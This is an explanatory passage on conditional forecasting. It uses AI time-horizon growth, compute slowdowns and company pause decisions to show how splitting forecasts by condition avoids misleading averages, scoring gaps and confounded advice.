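When an outcome depends on a decision, a forecaster can give a separate probability for each choice. If A is the outcome and C the condition, the overall probability is

P(A) = P(A | C) × P(C) + P(A | not C) × P(not C)

where P(A | C) means the probability of A if C happens.

For example, let A be the event that AI systems reach a time horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, by the end of 2028. Suppose the horizon was 40 hours in November 2026 and has been doubling every 3.6 months. It needs to grow fifty-fold, or 5.6 doublings. If computing keeps growing at its current rate, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours in July 2028. If the growth rate of computing halves immediately, the doubling time under Whitfill's rule becomes 7.2 months, and the date moves to spring 2030.

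Both dates are uncertain, so a forecaster might give A a 70% chance if growth continues and a 15% chance if it halves. These percentages are only for illustration. If the forecaster also thinks there is a 40% chance that growth will halve, the overall probability is

0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 15% = 48%

Now suppose Congress passes a law that limits computing, and the forecaster raises the chance of a slowdown to 80%. The overall probability falls to 26%, even though the forecaster's beliefs about how AI works have not changed. Someone who saw only the two totals might think the forecaster had become less confident in the technology.

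Keeping the branches separate also prevents a misleading average. The average of the two dates, weighted by their original probabilities, is early 2029, which is more than half a year later than the forecaster expects if growth continues and about a year earlier than the forecaster expects if it slows. A company that planned for early 2029 would probably have the wrong date whether growth continued or slowed.

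When a forecaster predicts what would happen under each of two conditions, only the forecast for the condition that comes true can be scored. Even a large error in the other forecast will never be discovered. This matters less over many questions, because different conditions come true each time, but a decision to slow down all of AI may happen only once.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to mistake for advice. Suppose 1,000 companies each decide whether to pause, and a pause always halves the risk of an accident. At 300 of them, the models are dangerous, and the chance of an accident is 40% if the company doesn't pause. At the other 700, that chance is 4%. Companies with dangerous models usually notice the signs, so 240 of the 300 pause, compared with 70 of the 700.

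| | Companies | Expected accidents | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | 310 | 49 | 16% |
| Did not pause | 690 | 49 | 7% |

A forecaster who said that accidents were more than twice as likely after a pause would be perfectly calibrated, but a company that decided not to pause because of this forecast would double its risk. Real forecasts could easily mislead companies in the same way, since OpenAI paused in 2026 because its models had already caused trouble. For a forecast to guide a decision, its condition has to leave out the company's reasons for pausing. One way is to ask how many accidents there would be if a law made every company wait 90 days, whatever the state of its models.
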